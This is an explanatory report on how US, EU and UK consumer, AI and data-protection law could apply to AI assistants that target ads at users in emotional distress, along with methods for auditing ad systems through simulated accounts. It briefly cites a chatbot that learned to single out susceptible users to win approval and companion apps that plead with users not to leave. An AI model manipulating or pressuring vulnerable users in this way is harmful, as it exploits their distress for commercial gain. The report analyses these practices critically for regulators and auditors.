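This evidence supports a claim of unfairness because it shows both the loss and the difficulty of avoiding it. Money left people's accounts without their agreement, and a test showed that they couldn't find how to get it back. The grieving woman agreed to her loan, so she would have to argue that her agreement should count for less than usual, which is much easier to dispute.

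An agency that waited for a million complaints about emotional selling might never receive them. A parent notices $140 of charges on a card statement, but most shoppers in the bookshop experiment did not notice they were being steered.

### Amazon's screens, surveys and memos

The largest of these settlements concerned Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes free delivery. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC said would cover an estimated 35 million consumers. Amazon said it and its executives had always followed the law, according to Fortune (2025).

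Much of the case rested on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law that covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

Eight days before the settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025) on how much of this the FTC could establish without a trial. The ruling is especially useful to auditors because it sorts the evidence by what each piece could prove.

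Screenshots showed that Amazon collected people's billing details on one page and disclosed the terms of Prime on the next. They were enough for the judge to hold that no reasonable jury could find that Amazon had disclosed the terms first. Amazon's expert could show where the terms appeared, which didn't address the timing.

The other questions depended on what customers understood, and the evidence on that conflicted. The FTC had a survey indicating that people had enrolled without informed consent, and records showing that many who failed to cancel did not use Prime in the next 90 days. Amazon had studies and expert testimony indicating that people recognised the buttons and could complete the cancellation. The judge left the questions of clear disclosure, consent and simple cancellation to a trial, which the settlement made unnecessary.

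Internal documents mattered to whether executives could be held personally liable. An executive can be liable for a company's breach if they took part in it or had authority to control it, and knew about the deception or were recklessly indifferent to it. Two Amazon executives in charge of Prime had received memos reporting that some members had not known they were signing up. The judge held that both would be personally liable if the FTC proved Amazon's violations, even though they testified that they had intended no wrong. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) had alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected a simpler cancellation process because it would reduce profits.

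That part of the ruling suggests that an audit can be useful even if it doesn't prove a violation. Sending the results to the company gives its managers a reason to investigate. If they do nothing after reading that their assistant presses bereaved users to borrow, they will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know.

ROSCA could also apply directly to some emotional selling. Relaxation apps often charge through subscriptions that renew automatically. If an assistant signed up an anxious user for one during a conversation and took the payment details before giving the terms, the transcript could show the breach, which wouldn't depend on the user's mood. ROSCA allows civil penalties, whereas a first breach of Section 5 alone generally brings no fine. Companies that settle under Section 5 face penalties if they break the resulting order, up to $50,120 per violation at the time of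 the BetterHelp settlement.

### Has the FTC ever punished emotional timing?

None of these four cases depended on a company timing a sale to someone's emotional state. The closest was BetterHelp, where an FTC official said that people who seek help with their mental health do so "in a moment of vulnerability". But the charges concerned promises, consent and data, and would have been much the same however users felt when they filled in the questionnaire.

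Two cases from the 1970s, both cited in the FTC's unfairness statement, come closer to emotional pressure. In one, the Arthur Murray dance studios used emotional, high-pressure selling, with teams of salesmen who refused to let customers leave the room until they signed a contract. The other, Travel King, was about promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill patients.

The dance studio and Travel King cases both involved far more than good timing, since the studios held people in a room and the cures in Travel King didn't work. By contrast, an assistant's user can close the window, and a loan does provide the money. Travel King is still useful on remedies. The case was mainly about deception, but the FTC gave the patients' special susceptibility as one reason to ban the ads outright rather than require fuller disclosure. Evidence that an assistant misled grieving people in particular might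 likewise justify a stricter order, even if proving the offence did not require proving their grief.

### Guidance on disguised ads and chatbots

A policy from the FTC (2016) applies the deception test to native advertising, meaning ads that resemble the articles or search results around them. Such an ad is deceptive if its format misleads reasonable people about who is behind it and this is likely to affect their behaviour. Paying for a hidden instruction to promote one lender, and presenting the result as neutral advice, would conflict with this policy. A clearly labelled ad would not, even if software had timed it to a bereavement, because the policy concerns whether people can recognise an ad, not why it appeared.

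The FTC staff report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (September 2022) describes manipulative designs, including disguised ads, false countdown clocks, buried fees, obstacles to cancelling, and buttons that shame people for saying no. Amazon used the last tactic in a link reading "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery", and its settlement requires a clear button to decline. A chatbot can shame a user in a similar way, with a sentence written for that person. The report's categories are useful for coding transcripts, but a staff report doesn't create new legal duties.

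The FTC's most relevant advice on AI came in *The Luring Test*, a May 2023 post by FTC attorney Michael Atleson. It advised companies to separate paid from unpaid material in a chatbot's output, and to tell people when a commercial relationship was steering them towards a product. The FTC has since removed the post from its website, along with Atleson's June 2024 post about the risks of people's attachment to chatbots, *Succor borne every minute*. Neither post was binding, and removing them did not change Section 5. The main effect is to make it harder to argue that a company had clear warning of how the FTC would treat emotional selling by a chatbot.

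The FTC continued to examine chatbots, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to supply information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and use personal information from conversations, with particular attention to children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

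### Questions from Congress

On 22 January 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies about advertising in chatbots. Markey (2026) warned that companies could suggest products "at heightened moments of emotional vulnerability", which is very close to the definition of affect-targeted persuasion. In the letter to OpenAI, he asked the company to explain in writing by 12 February how it would keep ads out of sensitive conversations, whether it would use those conversations for advertising, and whether it had tested its recommendations for manipulation.

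Anthropic publicly announced in February that Claude would stay free of ads, which addressed the main question put to it. Markey's sharpest question to OpenAI was whether a conversation during a crisis could influence the ads a user sees later in an unrelated chat. A promise about where ads appear would not cover this, so a lawyer would also have to check what OpenAI had said about its use of past chats and memories.

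### State law

States have their own bans on unfair and deceptive practices, which their attorneys general enforce. In many states consumers can also sue under these laws, which they can't do under Section 5. In August 2025 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating Meta and Character.AI over chatbots presented as mental health tools. One of Paxton's concerns, similar to the FTC's theory in BetterHelp, was that the chatbots claimed confidentiality while the companies' terms allowed them to use conversations for targeted advertising.

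Newer state laws deal mostly with emotional harm rather than selling. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states that year, and 16 states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July. Most of this legislation aimed to prevent dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten of the new laws had provisions specifically for minors. States acted despite a White House executive order that discouraged burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

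Utah has gone furthest towards regulating emotionally targeted ads. Its HB 452, in force since May 2025, applies to mental health chatbots, meaning those that the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. The supplier may not use what a user types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. Any ad in the conversation needs a clear label. The law doesn't require proof that the user was distressed, that the message was manipulative or that anyone lost money. Evidence that the ad changed with the user's input would establish most of what must be proved, and a matched control is designed to provide that evidence.

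The law is narrow and probably wouldn't cover a general assistant unless people could reasonably take it for a therapist. JCOTS argues that it makes little sense for policy to separate companion products from general chatbots that people use for companionship, since both can hold the same emotional conversations. The same objection applies to a special rule for therapy chatbots. A user may tell ChatGPT the same things they would tell a therapy app, but have less protection from advertisers.

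Disclosure laws could also apply to emotionally targeted prices. Since November 2025, New York has required many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. If a florist's system charged a customer more after reading about their bereavement, the florist might have to display that notice, but the law would not forbid the higher price.

### What an auditor would have to show

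Companies settled all four federal cases, so "sufficient" evidence usually means evidence that led a company to pay. The Amazon case was the only one in which a judge ruled on any of the evidence.

| Legal theory | What the auditor must show | Evidence in past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise about where ads appear (deception) | The promise in force that day, and a meaningful rate of ads in conversations it covers | None of the four cases tested ad placement. In BetterHelp, sign-up promises and contrary data use led to a settlement |
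| Broken promise about data (deception) | The promise, and use of sensitive disclosures to choose ads | BetterHelp: privacy promises set against data sent to advertising platforms |
| False sales claim (deception) | A claim that is untrue and likely to affect a choice | Credit Karma: rejection rates, with the company's A/B tests as proof of knowledge |
| Advertising disguised as advice (deception) | A commercial relationship, and a format that would mislead a reasonable user | The native-advertising policy sets the test, but none of the four cases turned on it |
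| Charges without agreement (unfairness) | Lost money that users could not reasonably avoid losing | Epic: complaints, staff warnings and failed user tests |
| Improper subscription sale (ROSCA) | Late or unclear terms, missing consent or difficult cancellation | Amazon: screenshots settled the order of the pages, while surveys left the other questions for trial |
| Exploiting distress (unfairness) | Stronger selling after a disclosure, substantial loss, no reasonable way to avoid it and no outweighing benefit | Arthur Murray and Travel King are the nearest, and both involved coercion or fraud |
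| Ads based on a user's input (Utah) | A mental health chatbot whose ads change with what the user types | Matched conversations should be suitable evidence, but none of the four federal cases tested this rule |

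## What do European and British rules say about selling to vulnerable people?

European law comes closer than American law to explicitly covering emotionally timed selling. Since 2005, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required courts to consider whether a trader exploited a customer's misfortune. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive. Newer EU laws on AI, online platforms and personal data may also apply. We can apply each law to the bereaved woman who says she can't think straight and then sees an ad for a florist, a holiday or a payday loan.

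### The general test in the 2005 directive

Article 5 of the directive bans a commercial practice if it both falls short of professional diligence and is likely to impair customers' ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that line of business.

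The florist's ad doesn't fail either condition. The loan ad might fail both if the system chose it because the woman said she couldn't think straight. OpenAI's policy bars ads from conversations centred on a bereavement, and a regulator could cite it as evidence of what careful operators do.

Showing a breach of the directive doesn't require proof of a sale. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive also covers decisions directly linked to a purchase, such as entering a shop. Clicking through to a lender's website is a similar step.

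Courts normally judge a sales practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In a 2024 case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender, the Court of Justice accepted that biases in thinking can impair even this consumer's decisions. But it held that offering a loan together with an unrelated insurance policy is not always unfair.

Courts apply a stricter standard, based on the average member of a vulnerable group, if the practice is likely to affect only that group, the group is clearly identifiable, and the trader could have foreseen the effect. Article 5(3) lists "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" as sources of vulnerability, but not grief. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats the list as open and says that vulnerability can depend on context, but it does not bind judges.

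### Exploiting a misfortune

The directive's rules on aggressive practices fit the woman's case better. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence and is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists what a court should consider, including whether the trader knowingly exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement".

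A parent's death two days ago is plainly such a misfortune. However, Article 9 only helps a court decide whether there was undue influence, and the court must still find pressure. One discreet loan ad would probably not be enough, but a persistent sales agent might be, as under the American unfairness test. The woman's reliance on the assistant for advice could establish the position of power.

The 2021 guidance gives an example very close to affect-targeted persuasion, in which a trader learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their life and uses this to time emotional advertisements. The Commission says such practices could amount to undue influence, depending on the circumstances. No other official EU text comes as close to describing the conduct in the leaked Facebook document.

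The requirement that the trader be aware of the misfortune is hard to apply when software does the targeting. The lender may never see the conversation. The assistant's operator receives the woman's message, but probably no employee reads it. A court could treat information in a company's systems as known to the company, or it could require that someone at the company knew it. Managers who had received an auditor's findings would find it harder to claim they didn't know, as in the Amazon case.

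The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including lying about a deadline to force a quick decision and failing to disclose that a seller paid for a higher place in search results. If a florist's agent invented a Thursday deadline, the auditor would have to show that the deadline was false but not that the woman was grieving.

### The AI Act's two bans

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The two relevant bans apply only when a system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

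Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The ban applies if distortion is either the objective or the effect, so it does not require intent, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission's February 2025 guidelines add that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it. On that reading, the ban would cover behaviour like that in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, where a chatbot learned to single out susceptible users because doing so earned approval.

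Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", even if they use no manipulative technique. The ban covers only those sources of vulnerability, which don't include sadness or grief. The European Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness and "grievances", which apparently means grief, because anyone may experience them. They add that exploiting such states could still break Article 5(1)(a).

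By contrast, the guidelines say that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation. Their example is an AI system that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in severe financial difficulty. Article 5(1)(b) could therefore apply if the woman said she had lost her job and couldn't pay for the funeral. Long-term depression might also count as a disability.

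The requirement to show significant harm is the biggest obstacle to applying either ban. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and under the guidelines its significance depends on how severe, lasting and reversible it is, and on how vulnerable the person was. Buying wreaths would not cause significant harm, and one overpriced holiday probably wouldn't either. A $60 loan fee also falls short, but a loan that the borrower repeatedly rolled over into a larger debt might qualify. Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to a group, so a regulator could try to add up many small losses. The Act's preamble protects common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws, so consumer law matters even in an AI Act case.

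### Emotion read from text

The AI Act's separate rules on emotion recognition don't cover a system that reads only text. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The words "I can't think straight" are not biometric data, so the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that infer emotion from what someone writes, although they include systems that infer it from how someone types.

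If the ad system detected from the woman's trembling voice that she was upset, the operator would be running an emotion recognition system and would have to tell her so. These rules would not apply if the system detected the same thing from a transcript of her words, which is an odd result for assistants that people can both type to and talk to. An auditor testing a voice assistant should therefore vary tone and wording separately.

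### Platforms and search engines

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has rules that would suit this problem well if they applied to assistants. Article 25 bans online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Article 26(3) bans them from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health data. Article 28(2) bans profiling-based ads to users the platform knows with reasonable certainty are minors.

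All three apply only to an online platform, which the DSA defines as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A private conversation with ChatGPT does not obviously fit that definition. ChatGPT's search function is closer to a search engine. OpenAI reported that the function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025. The Commission can designate a service as "very large" at 45 million, and in early 2026 it was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT's search function.

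These three articles bind only platforms, so designating OpenAI's service as a very large search engine would not make them apply. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks that its service poses to society, and to publish an archive of its ads. The articles already apply to Facebook and Instagram. If Meta began using EU users' conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see there, Article 26(3) would forbid it to profile them based on what they said about their health.

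Even on a platform, Article 25 does not cover practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. A sales push that exploits grief would usually fall under the directive, so Article 25 would usually not apply to it.

### When a mood is health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to data about a person's physical or mental health. A company may use such data only under a short list of exceptions, and the realistic one for advertising is explicit consent. A company can breach this rule even if the ad neither worked nor hurt anyone.

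The Court of Justice interprets sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it held that data are sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive facts from them. In 2024 it held that customers' orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even if the buyer might be ordering for someone else. The inference doesn't have to be certain, but it must be about health. "I've been treated for depression since spring" clearly qualifies. "I feel so anxious that I can't sleep" probably does, since it describes a symptom. Grief is a normal reaction to a death, so "my mother died on Sunday" reveals little about the user's health, but a system that labelled the user "at risk of depression" would create health data.

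The same disclosure can therefore matter under one law and not under another. The table gives the most likely readings.

| Disclosure | Misfortune under the 2005 directive | Vulnerability under AI Act Article 5(1)(b) | Health data under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My mother died on Sunday and I can't think straight" | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| "I lost my job and can't pay the rent" | Probably | Probably | No |
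| "I've been treated for depression for years" | If it impairs judgement | Probably, as a disability | Yes |
| "I feel so anxious that I can't sleep" | If severe | Not unless lasting | Probably |
| "I'm a bit lonely tonight" | No | No | No |

A test that used only disclosures of bereavement would miss the stronger claims under the AI Act and the GDPR, so an auditor should also include disclosures that could support those claims.

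OpenAI switched off personalised ads in the European Economic Area, but its ad system still processes the current conversation, so the company still needs a lawful basis for that under the GDPR. A filter that withholds ads from distressed people needs one too, because it has to process what they said about their health.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly instead of through 27 sets of national rules. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new law would keep the directive's general test, its rules on aggressive practices and its list of banned practices. The switch to a regulation also prepares for the Commission to enforce consumer law itself in some cross-border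 cases, where it could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

The most important change for the grieving woman is to the definition of a vulnerable group. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), Article 5(3) would cover disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Passing worry or a bad day would not qualify. The wording on misfortune comes from Article 9 of the directive, where it only helps to show undue influence and the trader must know about the misfortune. In Article 5(3), it would let a court consider how a practice affects the average grieving person, and the trader would only have to be able to foresee the vulnerability. That would largely remove the problem of whether software can "know" about a death.

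Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban all traders, not just platforms, from running online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". An accompanying list bans ten dark patterns. One is presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. A chatbot that responds to a customer's "no" with "your mother would have wanted a proper funeral" seems to do that. It is less clear whether a sentence that a model generates during a conversation is part of the "interface", and the European Parliament could usefully clarify this.

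The proposed rules on personalised advertising are narrower than earlier debate suggested. Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling if the trader uses sensitive data or is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor. The Commission's impact assessment had preferred a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves this out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a "lawful business model" (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). An ad system that timed loan offers to follow a bereavement without using health data would therefore not breach Article 12, though it might breach Article 10 or the rules on aggressive practices.

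Customers would get slightly more protection on prices. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A florist that profiled customers and charged the newly bereaved more for a wreath could break this rule.

### Chatbots, agents and the burden of proof

Article 17 of the proposal recognises that some AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, and the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. The proposal could cover the pleading farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded on companion apps. But the main remedy is an off switch, and Article 17 deals with time spent rather than sales. Companies would also have to let existing customers reach a human if a chatbot can't solve their problem, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission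 to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* had noted that EU law contained no such right across all sectors.

Article 26 covers agents that can conclude contracts for their users. A consumer could choose to approve every purchase, only some, or none. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation regardless of that choice. The law firm William Fry, in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), compares this to a duty of loyalty. It resembles the duty of fair dealing that Calo discusses for estate agents.

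If the woman let an agent order the flowers, she would learn that the florist had paid to be suggested. She would not have that protection for the loan, because Article 26 excludes financial services. Disclosure is also not a strong remedy, since most people in the bookshop experiment chose a sponsored book despite a label and a warning.

The burden of proof matters because outsiders can see an ad but not the reason it appeared. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission consulted on reversing the burden. The European Consumer Organisation's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (BEUC, 2026) recommended that businesses have to prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. DSA Observatory (2026) argued for a reversal because companies can hide unfair practices in the way a service is built. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association,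 warned that a reversal would lead to defensive over-compliance.

The German online retailers' association bevh believes the draft does shift part of the burden of proof. Its lawyer Elisa Rudolph says in APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026) that traders will have to prove they did not know an ad's target group included vulnerable customers. This is an opponent's reading of the draft, and the shift it describes is narrower than the one BEUC requested. If bevh is right, an operator whose system had just received the woman's message would struggle to prove it did not know she was vulnerable.

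### Objections to the proposal

The proposal is not yet law. As of mid-November 2026, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had taken a position. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, so they can't cover anything an auditor finds this year.

Technology companies object most strongly to the new definition of vulnerability. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out the position of CCIA Europe, an industry association. The association calls the definition vague and subjective. It warns that companies may have to monitor users and process sensitive information to work out who is vulnerable, which would conflict with the GDPR's principle of collecting as little data as possible. It also complains that several authorities would police similar conduct under different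 laws.

The privacy objection has some merit for an ordinary web shop, which knows little about its visitors' moods. Articles 12 and 13 partly address it, since they say that traders need not process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. The objection is weaker for an assistant, because the woman has already typed that her mother died and the ad system may be reading the conversation. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because a company can't easily tell in advance whether a court will find a divorce, a bad exam or a month of overtime grave enough.

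Critics on the other side think the draft protects too few people. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that the law shouldn't divide people into average and vulnerable consumers, because exhaustion, loneliness, distress or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Domínguez de Olazábal also objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies have designed and tested to keep them using the product.

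Academics have been more favourable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the draft's recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. They criticise the act's title because the law would cover sales in shops and on doorsteps as well as online, and they want the Commission to have the power to update the whole list of banned practices, not only the digital part. They leave open whether the draft protects consumers well enough from AI agents and personalised prices. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, consider the act an important adaptation that could work if authorities enforce it consistently.

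### The British rules

The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the 2005 directive in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The consumer rules took effect in April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can now fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. The tests for professional diligence and undue influence remain similar to the EU's.

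The British definition of vulnerability is already wider. It includes age, physical or mental health, credulity and "the circumstances they are in", and those circumstances do not have to be grave enough to impair judgement. A bereavement fits easily, and a stressful month might. ChatGPT has carried ads in Britain since the summer of 2026, so an auditor could use this definition now. A payday lender would also have to follow the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority, which lists bereavement in its guidance among the life events that can make a customer vulnerable.

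### Intent, effect or harm

These rules differ in what an auditor or regulator must prove, but none requires proof that a company intended to harm a distressed person.

| Rule | Intent or knowledge | Effect on a decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 directive, general test | No, but a group's vulnerability must be foreseeable | Likely effect | No |
| 2005 directive, exploited misfortune | Trader knew of the misfortune and used it to influence the decision | Likely effect | No |
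| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | No, if distortion is the effect | Yes | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| DSA, Article 26(3) | No | No | No |
| GDPR, health data | No | No | No |
| Digital Fairness Act proposal, Article 5(3) | Foreseeable vulnerability | Likely effect | No |
| Digital Fairness Act proposal, Article 12 (sensitive data) | No | No | No |
| Digital Fairness Act proposal, Article 13 (prices) | Reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable | No | Reasonably likely |
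| UK Act of 2024, vulnerable groups | Foreseeable vulnerability | Likely effect | No |

The rules on sensitive data are the easiest to test from outside. If an ad appears repeatedly after a user writes "I've been treated for depression" but not after a matched control message, that is good evidence that the system used health data, and the auditor doesn't have to show that the ad persuaded anyone. For the consumer rules, an auditor would have to combine the transcripts with experiments on how distressed people respond. The AI Act also requires evidence of serious loss, which for a loan would mean following borrowers for months.

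## What have audits with simulated accounts found about assistant advertising?

Outsiders can't read an ad system's code, but they can open accounts that resemble different customers and record which ads each one receives. Researchers call this a sock-puppet audit. The first such audit of ChatGPT found that accounts modelled on poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. It compared accounts by income and racial group, not by emotional state.

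### Fake customers

Audits with simulated accounts build on a method that civil rights groups have long used to test for housing discrimination. The groups send pairs of testers, one Black and one white but with matching incomes and stories, to ask about the same flat. *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, adapts this method to software and sets out five ways to study a platform: reading its code, surveying its users, sending it automated requests, running fake accounts, or recruiting real people to carry out set tasks.

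Fake accounts offer the most control, because a researcher can make two of them differ in only one respect. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers often hide that the accounts are fake so that the results stay realistic. As the title suggests, this can conflict with anti-fraud laws.

Two accounts may also see different ads simply because campaigns start and stop all day. In a 2013 study of Google search, Hannak and colleagues controlled for such differences by running identical accounts at the same time. They treated any difference between these accounts as noise and counted only larger differences as personalisation. By that measure, Google personalised 11.7% of results.

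AdFisher, a tool described in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015), added random assignment and a statistical test. It launched automated browsers with no history, randomly split them into groups, gave each group a different experience and collected the ads that Google showed them. In the best-known experiment, 1,000 browsers visited job sites, half with the gender in Google's ad settings set to male and half with it set to female. Google showed a career coaching service's ad for jobs paying over $200,000 to the male group 1,852 times and to the female group 318 times.

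Another AdFisher experiment bears more directly on the targeting of vulnerable people. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse later received ads for a rehabilitation centre, while the control group did not. Google's settings page, which was meant to show people what the company had inferred about them, did not change. However, those websites included the centre's own, so the centre may just have been advertising to everyone who had visited its site, a common practice called retargeting.

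### Telling a pattern from chance

AdFisher uses a permutation test, which needs no assumptions about how ad counts are distributed. In a small version of the experiment, with invented numbers, four of eight new accounts are chosen at random to visit websites about addiction. AdFisher then counts the rehabilitation ads among the next 100 ads shown to each of the eight accounts.

| Group | Rehabilitation ads seen by each account | Average |
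|---|---|---|
| Visited the websites | 9, 7, 6, 4 | 6.5 |
| Did not visit | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 2.5 |

The averages differ by 4. If the visits had no effect, each account would have seen the same number of ads in either group, so we can reshuffle the group labels and see how often chance produces a gap this large. There are 70 ways to pick four accounts out of eight, and only two give the first group a lead of 4 or more. One is the real split, and the other swaps the account with 4 ads for the one with 5. The p-value, the probability of such a result by chance, is 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03.

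That calculation assumes the researchers had predicted which group would see more ads. If they were looking for a gap in either direction, the mirror images of those two splits count too, and the p-value doubles to 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers therefore need to decide which question they are asking before they look at the data.

With a thousand browsers there are too many splits to list, so a computer tries a large random sample of them. AdFisher shuffled browsers only with others that had run at the same time, so that a campaign that started at noon wouldn't look like an effect of the treatment. Because a few ads among thousands will always differ between groups by chance, it used part of the data to find the ads that best separated the groups and the rest to test them.

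The test shuffles accounts rather than individual ads because ads shown to the same account share a history. Each account therefore counts as one observation, however many ads it has seen. The ChatGPT audit's 127,000 conversations came from 91 accounts, which limits how much confidence its findings deserve.

### Skewed delivery without targeting

Even a reliable gap between accounts doesn't show whether the advertiser or the platform caused it. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook and requested the same audience for each. The lumber job ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, the supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85% female, and the taxi company job ads reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook's software had predicted who would find each ad relevant and delivered it accordingly.

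The researchers tested whether the skew arose only because men and women clicked on different ads. They made some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank picture but software could still analyse it. The skew remained, which means the software was analysing the images in advance rather than only reacting to users.

Later audits of Meta have used the same approach. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) explains that Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad. Auditors therefore use voter records to build an audience of, for example, white people in one region and Black people in another, and infer viewers' race from Meta's report on where the ad appeared. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) used this method to check Meta's attempts to reduce discrimination in ad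 delivery.

An auditor can't easily copy this in ChatGPT. Advertisers there don't see the individual conversations that triggered their ads, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. An auditor who bought a loan ad would not learn whether it went mostly to people in distress, and would have to investigate from the user's side.

### The ChatGPT audit

For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 accounts to represent users from different income and racial or ethnic groups, and used 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) reuses the data and reports 127,801 conversations, or about 1,400 conversations and 40 ads per account.

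The researchers based the accounts on neighbourhood demographics, so "income" in the results means a neighbourhood's median household income, not a salary that a user mentioned. Each extra $1,000 of income lowered an account's odds of seeing an ad by 2%.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 2% reduction sounds trivial, but it compounds:

odds at the higher income = odds at the lower income × 0.98^(difference in thousands of dollars)

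If the odds of seeing an ad are multiplied by 0.98 for each additional $1,000, a difference of $50,000 multiplies them by about 0.36. For example, if accounts from a $40,000 neighbourhood saw an ad in 4% of conversations, the odds would be 4 to 96, or 0.042. In a $90,000 neighbourhood, the odds would fall to 0.015, or an ad in about 1.5% of conversations.

This extrapolation is rough, and the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size. A published figure of 0.98 could be rounded from anything between 0.975 and 0.985, which gives a multiplier between 0.28 and 0.47 across $50,000. The calculation also assumes that each $1,000 has the same effect at every income.

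Lurie and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between race and ads, and the income pattern held across racial groups. They caution that their sample was too small for firm conclusions about race. With 91 accounts divided among several groups, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

They also stress that they can't explain the income gap. Communicate Online suggests possible reasons, including advertisers' targeting, the value the system assigns to different audiences, and differences in the conversations the accounts had. Neighbourhoods also differ in ways other than income, such as which regional firms advertise there. So the finding is good evidence that the pattern existed in this experiment, but not that OpenAI set out to show poorer people more ads.

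The audit covered ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans, which *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) also discusses. The more expensive plans carry no ads, so the gap is probably wider among real users than among the simulated accounts.

### What the ads looked like

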